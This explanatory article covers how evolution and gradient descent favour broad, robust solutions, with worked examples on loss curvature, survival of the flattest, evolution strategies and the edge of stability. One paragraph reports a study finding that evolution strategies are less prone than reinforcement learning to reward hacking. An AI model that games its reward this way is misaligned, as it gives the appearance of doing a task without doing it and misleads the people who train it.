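# Inductive biases of gradient descent and evolution toward modular, general and goal-directed solutions

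## What is claimed and what the terms mean

An inductive bias is the tendency of a selection process to reach some solutions rather than others that score equally well. A selection process is any procedure that changes a system so that it scores better on some measure. The two best-known are biological evolution, which shaped organisms, and gradient descent, which engineers use to train neural networks. In both, an enormous number of solutions would work, but the results look far from random. Organisms have organs, and trained networks can handle examples that were not in their training data. Some researchers suspect a common cause. Both processes tend to reach solutions where small changes to the genes or parameters do little harm, and such solutions may also tend to be compressed, general, modular or even goal-directed.

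### Why good performance leaves the solution open

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its loss measures its error on known examples. The loss landscape is the surface formed by plotting the loss as a height above every possible combination of parameter values, with good settings at the bottoms of its valleys. Gradient descent calculates the slope of this surface at the current setting, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of examples.

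A toy model with two weights shows the difficulty. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the only training example pair the inputs (1, 1) with the answer 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−8, 10). For the new input (1, 0), these three predict 1, 2 and −8. All three fit the training example equally well, but gradient descent still reaches one particular solution, which depends on the starting weights. With squared error the slope is always the same in both weights, so a run from (0, 0) raises both by the same amount and stops at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest weights. A run from (3, 0) stops at (2.5, −0.5).

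Modern networks are in the same position on a much larger scale. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (Varma and Hassibi, 2025) describes the usual case, in which a model has far more parameters than data points. Infinitely many settings then fit the data completely but perform differently on new data, and the algorithm's bias determines which one training reaches. The toy example's answer does not carry over unchanged to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) identifies a data-dependent selection among the training examples in these networks that does not occur in linear models.

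The same surplus exists in evolution. A genotype is heritable information, such as a DNA or RNA sequence, and a phenotype is the trait or structure it produces. Mutation changes genotypes at random, and selection makes a genotype more common if its carriers leave more offspring. The fitness landscape is the counterpart of the loss landscape, but higher points on it are better, so evolution tends to move uphill while gradient descent moves downhill. "Optimum" here means either a peak in the fitness landscape or a valley floor in the loss landscape.

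Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011), in *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, computed the folded shape of all 16,777,216 RNA sequences that are twelve letters long. About 85% stay unfolded. The other 2,451,912 fold into just 57 shapes, with 218,567 sequences producing the most common shape and 54 the rarest. If only the shape affects fitness, selection for the most common one does not favor any of its 218,567 sequences over the others. A search that drew sequences at random would also find that shape about four thousand times as often as the rarest, regardless of which was fitter. According to *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve*, the number of shapes is about 1.8 to the power of the length, while the number of sequences is 4 to the power of the length, so each added letter more than doubles the average number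 of sequences per shape. Longer sequences are also unevenly distributed among shapes. In *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, about a tenth of the shapes account for over 93% of the sequences when sequences are 30 letters long and contain only G and C.

### Broad optima and robust optima

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, stated the general claim in *The Plan*, a post from December 2021. He wrote that real search systems find "broad" and robust optima rather than just any optima. Broad optima have basins that fill a lot of parameter or genome space, and robust ones are not broken by small changes in the distribution of the environment. He wrote that informal arguments lead from there to modularity, good generalisation, compression of information and goal-directedness, but that good formal versions of those arguments did not exist.

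A solution is broad (also called wide or flat) if its performance barely drops when its genes or weights change slightly and its surroundings stay the same. Robustness concerns changes to the surroundings while the system stays the same. For example, a key that still turns after its teeth have worn is broad, and one that still turns in a slightly rusted lock is robust. A solution can have either property without the other. An image classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them might be very broad and still fail on photos taken in summer. Biologists use "mutational robustness" for tolerance to changes in the genes, which is breadth in the sense used here.

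Wentworth expected solutions to be broad because natural selection cannot reach a design, however fit, if nearly everything close to it in mutation space is unfit. He thought the same was true of gradient descent. He expected solutions to be robust because both processes only sample their environments. Each generation lives through particular winters and each batch contains particular examples, so a solution that suits only one sample does badly on the next.

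One objection to the second argument is that evolution and gradient descent have no foresight, so they cannot prepare a system for a change that has not happened yet, and any apparent robustness must really be breadth. Wentworth conceded this for the optimisation of a single fixed function, but held that it does not apply when selection uses repeated random samples. That seems right for variation that occurs during selection, but it gives no reason to expect tolerance of changes outside the sampled range, such as the arrival of a predator from another continent.

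He wanted formal versions because he thought alignment research lacked answers to basic questions, such as whether an *E. coli* bacterium is an agent, whether a trained network has agents inside it, and how the objective a network has learned compares with the one its designers trained it on. He proposed proving selection theorems, which show that any system meeting a performance standard on some family of tasks must have a given structure. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* gives the template as "agents selected under criteria X has property Y", where Y might be a world model, general-purpose search or modularity.

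Older theorems of this family mostly constrain behaviour. Coherence theorems, for instance, show that an agent which never accepts a needlessly bad combination of bets acts as if it were maximising expected utility, but they do not describe its internal structure. Wentworth hoped that breadth and robustness would yield theorems about that structure. He argued that a proof explaining why modularity arises would still guide engineers building something new, whereas a curve fitted to past experiments would probably fail there. By *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), his main subject was natural abstraction, the question of which summaries of the world suit it so well that very different minds would use them. He still thought that singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models where many parameter settings are equivalent, or something like it, was probably a necessary tool.

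### Measuring width

A model that predicts a·b·x is trained on one example, in which the input 1 should give 1, so its squared error is (ab − 1)². If a is fixed at 1 and only b varies, the loss is (b − 1)², which has its minimum of zero at b = 1. If a is fixed at 10, the loss is (10b − 1)², which has its minimum of zero at b = 0.1. Raising b by 0.1 from the minimum increases the loss to 0.01 in the first case and to 1 in the second.

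The second derivative captures the difference: it is 2 in the first valley and 200 in the second. In general, near a minimum w* with second derivative h,

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½h(w − w*)²

so the range of values that keeps the extra loss below some small amount ε has width 2√(2ε/h). A hundred times the curvature leaves a tenth of the width.

With many parameters, the Hessian, the matrix of all the second derivatives, takes the place of h. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Researchers usually summarize them by the largest one or by their sum (the trace), and call either number the sharpness. If a and b can both vary, the eigenvalues at any perfect solution are 0 and 2(a² + b²). The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction along the curve ab = 1, where the model's predictions do not change. Degeneracy is the existence of such directions in parameter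 space, along which behaviour stays the same. The other eigenvalue is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although the two settings compute the same function. Sharpness is thus a property of a parameter setting, so inferring behaviour from width requires taking the parameter setting into account.

The local learning coefficient can distinguish a fairly flat valley from a very flat one where the curvature is zero and the Hessian cannot. It is the exponent for how fast the volume of low-loss settings shrinks as the permitted loss ε falls. For a loss of w², the permitted range of w shrinks as ε to the power ½. For w⁴, whose valley is flatter, the exponent is smaller, at ¼.

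### The properties that width might bring

Generalisation is good performance on cases that played no part in selection. A network generalises if, after training on some sums, it correctly adds unfamiliar numbers. A lookup table of the same training sums answers all of them correctly but cannot answer any others, so it does not generalise.

Compression means that a solution has a short description length, so few bits are enough to specify it as precisely as its performance requires. The rule for addition is far shorter than a table of all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100. Counting parameters can mislead, because a programmer could pack the whole table into the digits of a single parameter, which would then need as many bits as the table.

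Modularity is division into parts that interact strongly inside and weakly between. Biologists can swap a bacterium's receptor circuit for another, and the cell will follow a different chemical with the rest of its machinery unchanged. For networks of nodes and links, the usual measure is a score that the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as

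Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

where the sum runs over the modules of a proposed division, l is the number of links inside the module, d is the summed degree of its nodes (each node's degree is its number of links), and L is the number of links in the whole network. The first term is the fraction of all links that fall inside the module. The second is the fraction that would fall there by chance if every node kept its degree and the links were otherwise random.

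Two triangles joined by one link form a network of 7 links, with 3 inside each triangle. The degrees in each triangle add up to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. If each triangle is a module, each contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.179, and Q ≈ 0.36. If the whole network is one module, Q is 0. In practice, an algorithm searches for the division with the highest Q. *Modularity and community structure in networks* (2006) ranks this approach among the most sensitive ways of finding modules.

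Fortunato and Barthélemy note that a score above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real modules, but that random networks can also score very high, so a value of Q means little without a random network of the same size for comparison. Even a plain ring of 30 nodes, where every node has two links and no part stands out, scores 0.63 when cut into five equal arcs. The measure can also miss real modules. In a ring of 30 tight clusters, each with five fully connected nodes, the correct division scores 0.876, but a division that merges neighbouring clusters into pairs scores higher, at 0.888.

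Q measures only structural modularity, the kind visible in the connections, whereas functional modularity concerns what the parts do. In a neural network the two can differ, because two strong connections may cancel each other's effect. Computing Q also requires choosing how to convert weights into links.

A system is goal-directed if an observer can predict its actions well from the outcome they bring about, even when circumstances change. A rat qualifies if it knows where the food is and takes another route when someone blocks the usual one. A thermostat narrowly fails to qualify. The goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts its switching in mild weather and in frost, but that prediction fails if someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, because the lamp's warmth keeps the heating off while the room goes cold.

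A system can be goal-directed without internal search, which is a computation inside the system that takes a goal and finds a plan for reaching it. A chess program that examines lines of play has internal search. A table that listed the program's move for every position would play identically and be just as goal-directed, but it would have no internal search.

### The causal links

The claim that selection favours such systems combines several causal claims. One is that search leads to width, width to compression, and compression to generalisation. Another is that modularity comes from width or from varied tasks, especially modularly varying goals, which are sequences of tasks that share subproblems but combine them differently. A third is that compression and varied tasks together lead to internal search. Each of these causal steps could be false even if the others are true. Deep learning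 theorists already separate some of them. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) separates the question of which solutions an algorithm prefers from the question of why large models do well on new data.

The toy model with two weights shows a bias that does not come from width. Its Hessian is the same at every perfect solution, yet gradient descent converges to (1, 1) because of where it starts and which way it can move. A wide region also does not help if the search cannot reach it. According to the volume hypothesis, trained networks generalise because simple functions fill more of parameter space and training finds solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. A comment on Wentworth's 2025 update objects that evolution and SGD search only their immediate neighbourhood, so finding a solution depends on whether it can be built in small steps that each improve performance.

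A short description can be a bad one. The rule "every patient is healthy" is about as short as a diagnostic rule can be, but it misses every sick patient. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) gives a mathematical case against trusting any single bias. In its simple model, the solutions with small weights can differ from those with low sharpness, and neither kind generalises best. The analysis covers only gradient descent on the full data set, not SGD, which uses random batches.

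It is hard to tell what causes modularity. Wentworth argues that modular designs sit on broad peaks, but a network could just as well become modular because connections carry a penalty, regardless of how broad the peak is. Whether a system develops internal search depends on its tasks. Wentworth argues that a system facing many different situations does better to compute its choices as needed than to store them all in advance. When there are few situations, a lookup table may be the shorter solution.

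## How evolution comes to favour robust genotypes

The first causal link, from selection to width, arises in evolution because mutation kills some offspring before they can reproduce. A lineage's growth rate depends on both how many offspring its members have and how many of those survive their mutations, so a genotype that tolerates mutation well can outgrow one that reproduces faster.

### Fitness multiplied by survival

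Suppose that each offspring receives U new mutations on average, and that a share d of all possible mutations is lethal while the rest do nothing. If mutations occur independently, the number of lethal ones per offspring follows a Poisson distribution with mean Ud, so the chance of having none is e^(−Ud). If each member has f offspring per generation, the lineage multiplies each generation by

f × e^(−Ud)

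Genotype A has a fitness f of 2.0, but 90% of its mutations are lethal. Genotype B has a lower fitness, 1.5, but only 30% of its mutations are lethal.

| Mutations per genome (U) | Growth of A | Growth of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.83 | 1.46 |
| 0.48 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.11 |

The two lineages grow equally fast at a mutation rate of U = ln(2.0/1.5) / (0.9 − 0.3) ≈ 0.48, and B outgrows A at any higher rate. At one mutation per genome, A's lineage shrinks even without a competitor, although an individual A still has more offspring than an individual B.

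When some mutations are harmless, genotypes can differ in how many harmless mutations they have, and selection can act on that difference. Population geneticists missed this for more than thirty years. In 1966 Kimura and Maruyama calculated that the average fitness of an asexual population is e^(−U) times that of its fastest replicator, whatever the fitness landscape. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) points out that this result holds only if the fastest replicator has no harmless mutations.

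### Survival of the flattest

Most real mutations are neither lethal nor harmless, so biologists usually picture the competition as one between a population on a high, narrow fitness peak and another on a lower, wider one. At low mutation rates, both populations stay near their summits and the one on the higher peak wins. At high rates, mutation pushes most of the first population down its steep slopes but lowers the second's fitness only slightly, so the second can win. Schuster and Swetina worked this out in 1988 for peaks of nearly equal height.

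In 2001 Wilke, Adami and three colleagues tested the idea with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for limited resources. They started two populations from each of 40 ancestors and let them evolve for 1,000 generations in identical environments, except that one population in each pair mutated four times as often as the other. In twelve pairs, the strain that evolved at the lower mutation rate replicated at least 50% faster than its counterpart, and in two of those pairs more than ten times as fast.

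The team then made the strains in these twelve pairs compete at various mutation rates. Every time, the faster strain won at low rates and went extinct at high ones. The researchers could predict the mutation rate at which the winner would change by measuring how quickly each strain's average fitness fell as the rate rose. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, because the slower strains won at high rates despite a large disadvantage in speed. It is weaker evidence that high mutation rates usually produce strains that are so much slower, since the gap was smaller in the other 28 pairs.

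It is less clear what makes a genome robust. Digital organisms became more robust even when experimenters fixed their genome length, so they did not need to add unused code. Edlund and Adami, in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, found that as genomes adapted to a high mutation rate, the share of harmless mutations rose, in many cases to as much as 30%. The harm from one mutation also came to depend less on which other mutations the genome carried. Edlund and Adami interpret this as a loosening of the links between vital sections of the genome. This hints at modularity, but mutations can have independent effects without the genome being divided into parts.

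A slow, robust strain also has to start as a single mutant among faster-replicating competitors. Wilke simulated this for RNA sequences and found that such a mutant can take over if its descendants would form a strain with a higher overall growth rate than the competitors. Its chances depend mainly on how viable its own mutant offspring are, and its replication speed makes little difference.

### Tests in viruses and viroids

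RNA viruses are an obvious place to look for selection for robustness, because they mutate about once per genome per generation. But in 2003, Wilke and Adami knew of no clear case. In a frequently cited experiment, a strain of vesicular stomatitis virus took over when it made up a tenth of the starting population but not when it made up a thousandth. Robustness could explain this, but the strain could also have died out by chance when it was rare.

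Later evidence came from viroids, infectious plant RNAs that code for no proteins. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes a competition between two viroid species. One reproduced quickly, but few of its possible mutations left its folded shape intact. The other reproduced more slowly but could undergo many more mutations without losing its shape. The fast species won in ordinary plants, and the robust one won when the experimenters exposed the plants to mutation-causing ultraviolet light. The two species differ in many ways, so the robust one might have won because it withstood ultraviolet light better for some other reason. However, a second experiment with an RNA virus and two different mutagens had very similar results.

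The question matters for medicine because one proposed treatment would overload viruses with harmful mutations. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* lists greater robustness as one way a virus might become resistant to the treatment.

### Neutral networks

In these contests the robust genotype reproduced more slowly than its rival. Robustness can also spread among genotypes that are equally fit. For example, among RNA sequences that fold into the same shape, selection indirectly favours those whose mutants more often keep that shape.

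A neutral network is a set of equally fit genotypes, linked when they differ by a single mutation. *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen, 1999) calculates how a population spreads over such a network when everything outside it is much less fit. A simple example is a row of three genotypes, X–Y–Z. Y has two viable neighbours, while X and Z have one each. Mutants of Y are therefore twice as likely to be viable as mutants of X or Z, and Y also receives viable mutants from both sides. In a large population, the shares of X, Y and Z settle at 29%, 41% and 29%. The average individual then has 1.41 viable neighbours, compared with 1.33 if the population were evenly spread.

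For any network, each genotype's share of the population is proportional to its entry in the principal eigenvector of the network's adjacency matrix, a table of ones and zeros that shows which genotypes are linked. The population's average number of viable neighbours is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The mutation rate affects how quickly a large population reaches this distribution but not the distribution itself.

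A small population, by contrast, gains no extra robustness. If population size times mutation rate is far below 1, all individuals usually share one genotype. When a mutant occasionally appears, it disappears if the mutation is lethal, but if the mutation is harmless, its descendants sometimes replace everyone else. The whole population thus moves like a single random walker that is as likely to step from X to Y as from Y to X, so in the long run it spends equal time at all three genotypes.

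Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested this on a network of 51,028 RNA sequences, each 18 letters long, that fold into the same shape. On average, 12.0 of a sequence's 54 possible single mutants are also on the network. The theory predicted that this average would rise to 15.7 in a large evolving population, 31% higher than if the population were spread evenly over the network. Simulated populations of 10,000 reached that value whether they started from a sequence with 5 such mutants or one with 24. The full effect appeared only when population size times mutation rate exceeded about 500.

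*Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (2007) applies the theory to a laboratory experiment on an enzyme. A gene counted as viable if its enzyme kept at least 75% of the original's activity on a test chemical. The paper estimates from the results that the network's largest eigenvalue is 51% of all possible single-letter changes, which is above the average number of viable neighbours in the network. Some versions of the gene must therefore have more viable neighbours than others, and this variation lets a large population become more robust.

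### When the advantage disappears

At low mutation rates, robustness gives very little advantage. With U = 0.01, B's greater tolerance adds only 0.6% to its growth relative to A, so a rival as fragile as A would outcompete B by reproducing 1% faster. A large fitness difference can also outweigh robustness. If A reproduced ten times as fast as B, B would win only above about 3.8 mutations per genome.

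Population size matters because luck also affects who reproduces. As a rule of thumb, luck outweighs any advantage smaller than about one divided by the population size. At low mutation rates the advantage from robustness cannot be much larger than U, so the population has to be considerably larger than 1/U for selection to favour robustness.

The growth formula also assumes that lineages compete only through their growth rates. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* reports a simulation with interacting replicators in which strains on steep peaks beat strains on flat peaks in all but one pairing, although their overall replication rates were comparable. This may be partly because parasitic sequences were much more common among the strains on flat peaks. Sexual reproduction is another complication. Wilke and Adami expected it to strengthen selection for robustness,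 but nobody had studied the question in detail when they wrote.

Evolution can also favour robust genotypes that function less well. Above a mutation rate called the error threshold, a population loses the genetic information that made it fit. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, show in a very simple model that this loss resembles the displacement of one strain by a more robust one. Mutants of the functional sequence displace it because further mutation harms them less.

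### Evolution strategies as smoothing

Evolution strategies are algorithms that train a neural network in a loosely similar way. The version discussed here keeps one current setting of the parameters, called the parent. It makes copies of the parent, adds random noise of size σ to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the parent in the average direction of the noise, giving more weight to the copies that scored well. Researchers also call it a zeroth-order method because it does not need to calculate the slope of the loss.

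What the algorithm improves is the average performance of the whole cloud of copies. For a parameter setting θ with loss L and Hessian H, and random noise ε,

average of L(θ + σε) ≈ L(θ) + (σ²/2) × trace of H

The slope terms cancel because noise in opposite directions is equally likely. The curvature terms remain because noise in either direction across a valley raises the loss. The result is the original loss plus a penalty on sharpness.

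In the model a·b·x from the previous section, the trace is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). With σ = 0.1, the average loss over the cloud is therefore 0.02 at (1, 1) and 1.00 at (10, 0.1), so an evolution strategy should favour (1, 1). If the curvature is the same everywhere, as in the toy model with two weights, the penalty is constant and does not affect which setting is favoured.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, tested a larger version of this product model with 200 parameters. Ordinary gradient descent left the trace almost unchanged, while the noisy method steadily reduced it. They also proved that the noisy method approaches the flattest minimum when the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys). However, the number of steps in their guarantee grows with the fourth power of the number of parameters, which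 is far too many for a large network. When they fine-tuned a language model with 355 million parameters, both methods reduced the estimated trace, and gradient descent usually reduced it further, so noise in the parameters is not the only route to flatness.

### Robustness in trained networks

The best-known test predates the use of evolution strategies on language models. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) compared three ways of training networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. They used an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm, which mutates its best performers and keeps the best of the results, and TRPO, a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning (training by reward). They took ten networks from each method, all with similar scores, and tried 1,000 random perturbations of each.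 The networks from the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their performance than those from the other two methods.

The evolution strategy had an advantage in that test because it had trained with noise of the same size. More surprisingly, the genetic algorithm did worse than TRPO, even when the researchers tested its networks with the much smaller mutations it had used in training. In this case the method that looks most like natural evolution produced the most fragile networks, so mutation and selection do not guarantee robustness.

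In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to use evolution strategies to train all the parameters of language models with billions of parameters. They needed only 30 perturbed copies of the model per step. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, the method raised one 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. They also found the method less prone than reinforcement learning to reward hacking (scoring well in unintended ways). They attribute this to the cloud of perturbed models, since a trick has to work for many of them at once. That is plausible, but other differences between the two methods could also explain the result.

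Thirty random directions seem far too few for billions of parameters, and *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that the direct method is "ineffective and unstable" at this scale because nearly all the noise is perpendicular to the useful direction. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) agree that nearly all the noise is perpendicular but reject that conclusion. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of useful movement, but argue that it still improves because most irrelevant movement does little harm.

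This makes flatness easy to misread. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model with an evolution strategy and with GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. The evolution strategy moved the model about 90 to 110 times as far as GRPO did, and performance changed only gradually along its path. A random walk explains this without any search for flat regions. After 100 steps, a pure random walk with the same settings would have covered a distance of about 87, and the measured distance after the first task was 87.28.

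The drift did some harm. After training on four tasks in sequence, the model trained with the evolution strategy had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the GRPO version had risen to 78.3%. But the evolution strategy did better than GRPO on a test of following instructions.

Dailey and colleagues measured robustness by perturbing a model at different stages of training. Before fine-tuning, random noise barely changed its average score. *Neural Thickets* (2026) attributes such tolerance to a broad basin that the original training had produced. By step 100 of fine-tuning with the evolution strategy, the same noise clearly lowered the score, and by step 500 it lowered it further. For most of the run, all 30 perturbed copies were worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving because the differences between bad copies still showed which directions were better.

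The model therefore became more fragile even though the method penalises fragility. This is consistent with the smoothing formula, because the cloud's average can improve if the parent's gain is larger than the loss from growing sharpness. Noise could also do more damage once the model had become skilled, since it cannot much reduce a skill that a model barely has. A comparison like the humanoid one would be needed to tell whether the model was still more robust than an equally accurate one trained with gradients.

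## How gradient descent comes to favour wide minima

Unlike an evolution strategy, ordinary gradient descent follows the slope at a single point, so its rule contains no penalty on sharpness. In practice it can still move to wider minima because its steps can be too long to settle in a narrow valley, random errors in the slope can push it along the valley floor, and a straight step differs slightly from the curved path of steepest descent.

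### A valley of perfect solutions

The product model from the earlier sections shows all three effects. This time its loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)²

The factor ½ halves the earlier curvatures, so at any point on the valley floor, where ab = 1, the curvature across the valley is a² + b². This is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, 0.25).

Let r stand for the model's error, ab − 1. A step of size η subtracts ηrb from a and ηra from b. Multiplying this out gives an exact rule for the difference between the squares:

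new (a² − b²) = old (a² − b²) × (1 − η²r²)

On the valley floor the curvature equals √((a² − b²)² + 4), so anything that shrinks the difference between a² and b² also makes the endpoint flatter. With extremely small steps, this difference barely changes during training. A run from (2.2, 0.6) then ends at about (2.17, 0.46), where the curvature is 4.91, although much flatter perfect solutions exist. In this model, gradient descent with tiny steps has no tendency towards (1, 1).

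### Steps too long for a narrow valley

The simplest valley has one parameter x and the loss ½hx², where h is the curvature. The slope is hx, so one step gives

new x = (1 − ηh) × old x

The distance from the minimum shrinks only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which requires h < 2/η. If h is larger than that, every step overshoots the minimum and lands higher up on the opposite side.

For η = 0.5 the limit is 4. At (1, 1) the factor is 0, so a small displacement across the valley almost vanishes in one step. At (4, 0.25) the factor is about −7, so a small displacement switches sides and becomes about seven times as large.

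This calculation shows which minima the run cannot settle in, but not where it goes next. From (4, 0.26), the error grows from 0.04 to about 248 in four steps, and the run never recovers. A run from (2.2, 0.6) also bounces between the valley walls at first, and its loss rises from 0.05 to 0.37 in three steps. But these large errors shrink a² − b², which moves the run to a part of the valley wide enough for its steps. It settles at about (1.60, 0.63), where the curvature is 2.94.

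### The edge of stability

Real networks show a similar but more regular pattern. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained many kinds of network with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step. The sharpness, here the largest eigenvalue, usually rose until it reached 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. From then on, the loss went up and down from step to step but still fell over longer periods.

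One image classifier's sharpness climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when it was trained with steps small enough to imitate a continuous path. Ordinary gradient descent would have needed a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps to keep the sharpness below the limit throughout training. With a step size of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, it finished in 329 steps.

Gradient descent was therefore moving toward sharper regions, and the step size limited how sharp they could get. A further experiment supports this reading. The team trained a network with a step size of 0.01 until its sharpness levelled off near 200, then cut the step size by a third, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and levelled off at the new limit. The step size thus limits sharpness, but this is no reason to expect gradient descent to find the flattest solution available. The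 limit also matters less for wide networks, shallow networks and easy tasks, because sharpness rises less in these cases.

The product model has no such steady rise, so its run could settle well below the limit of 4. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that training on matrix factorisation problems, which include this model, often ends further below the limit than neural network training does. They constructed another simple function on which training does end just below 2/η, and explained why with a proof that covers a large region of starting points.

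### Why training hovers at the limit

If the valley really had constant curvature, crossing the limit would be fatal. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain the recovery by looking at how the curvature changes from place to place. Suppose the parameters are a distance x from the middle of the valley, in the direction u of greatest curvature. If S is the sharpness, the slope at that point is approximately

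slope in the middle + xS·u + ½x² × (direction in which S rises fastest, times its rate)

The middle term makes the run bounce from wall to wall, but its effect cancels over time because x keeps changing sign. The last term does not cancel, because it contains x², which is positive on both walls. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so each bounce also moves the parameters a little towards lower sharpness.

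This produces a feedback loop. When sharpness exceeds 2/η, the bounces grow, and larger bounces push the sharpness down faster. Once it falls below the limit, the bounces fade and the sharpness can rise again. The average squared size of the bounces has to be just large enough to cancel the rise:

average x² = 2 × (∇S · −∇L) / |∇S|²

Here ∇L and ∇S are the gradients of the loss and the sharpness. The smoothed path, which the researchers call a central flow, still reduces the loss but leaves out the part of the movement that would raise the sharpness above the limit. A larger step size therefore speeds up training and confines it to a smaller, flatter region.

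The derivation is informal, but its predictions are precise enough to test. On several types of network, the calculated path stayed close to the real one, and the formula correctly predicted the size of the bounces. The match was worse with very large step sizes, and errors were more common with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, than with squared error. The theory also assumes the original rise in sharpness, which nobody has explained.

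The exact limit applies only to full-batch training. With SGD, larger steps and smaller batches both lower the sharpness, but it does not settle at a value that can be calculated from the step size and batch size. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which removing SGD's movement along the direction of greatest curvature made the sharpness rise more than usual, which suggests a similar mechanism.

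### Noise that pushes along the valley

Random errors in the slope can lower curvature even when every step is short enough to be stable. The clearest case is label noise, where training slightly changes the correct answers at random at every step. In the product model, the target might switch randomly between 1 + δ and 1 − δ. The slope is then never zero, even at a perfect solution, so the run keeps jumping across the valley.

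The jumps cancel on average, but each jump from a perfect solution shrinks the difference between a² and b² by a fraction η²δ², whichever way the target moved. The weights therefore drift slowly along the valley to (1, 1), or to (−1, −1) if both are negative. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, a run from (4, 0.25) needs about 26,000 steps to halve the difference, but only about a dozen to return to the valley floor after a disturbance.

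Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version for networks trained on squared error with independent label noise. A parameter setting with zero training error attracts the run if and only if it is a local minimum, among zero-error settings, of the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. In the product model this average is a² + b², which equals the curvature across the valley.

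Their experiments also showed two separate stages of training. In one experiment, the network had to recover a matrix with 100 rows and columns but a simple underlying structure, using 2,500 measurements. The training error soon approached zero with or without label noise. The error on new measurements stayed high unless there was label noise, in which case it also fell to zero, but much later, after the slow drift.

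This first theorem covered only a tiny movement near one solution. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended it to long runs. They proved that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point, where the slope is zero, of

L + λR, with λ = ησ²/B

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise and B is the batch size. For small steps, the penalty R is about a quarter of the trace of the Hessian. For larger steps, it puts extra weight on the largest curvatures. In the product model with η = 0.1, the penalty is about twice the small-step approximation at (4, 0.25) and nearly equal to it at (1, 1).

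The proof requires a smooth model, a start near a solution with almost no training error, and a step size clearly below the stability limit. The loss must also not become too flat near its minima. Even then, a stationary point of the penalised loss is not necessarily the flattest solution.

Damian and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They started from two sets of weights that fitted all the training images but classified only 76% and 48% of new images correctly. When they trained the network with label noise, the trace of the Hessian fell and accuracy on new images rose. The first run matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within one percentage point of it. This shows that label noise can move a practical network away from a sharp solution, but it does not isolate flatness as the cause of the better accuracy.

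### When the noise has a different shape

Ordinary minibatch noise, by contrast, disappears when a network fits every training example perfectly, because the slope is then zero for each example and so for every minibatch. Plain SGD that starts at such a solution therefore stays there, however sharp the solution is. The same would happen in the product model with the data pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2), because any point with ab = 1 fits both.

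Real data often leave some noise in the gradients. Blanc and colleagues show that SGD with label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a data set containing two copies of each example with slightly different answers. No model can fit both copies exactly, so the loss gradients on individual examples never all reach zero. They suggest that other data that are hard to fit might have a similar effect. Text is a plausible example because the same passage can continue in many ways, but their theorem does not cover it.

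Li, Wang and Arora (2021) analysed other kinds of noise in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*. They let the step size η shrink towards zero while the number of steps grew in proportion to 1/η², which leaves enough time for the slow drift. Their theorem allows any pattern of noise, provided that the perfect solutions form a smooth surface and the loss curves in the same number of directions at every point on it.

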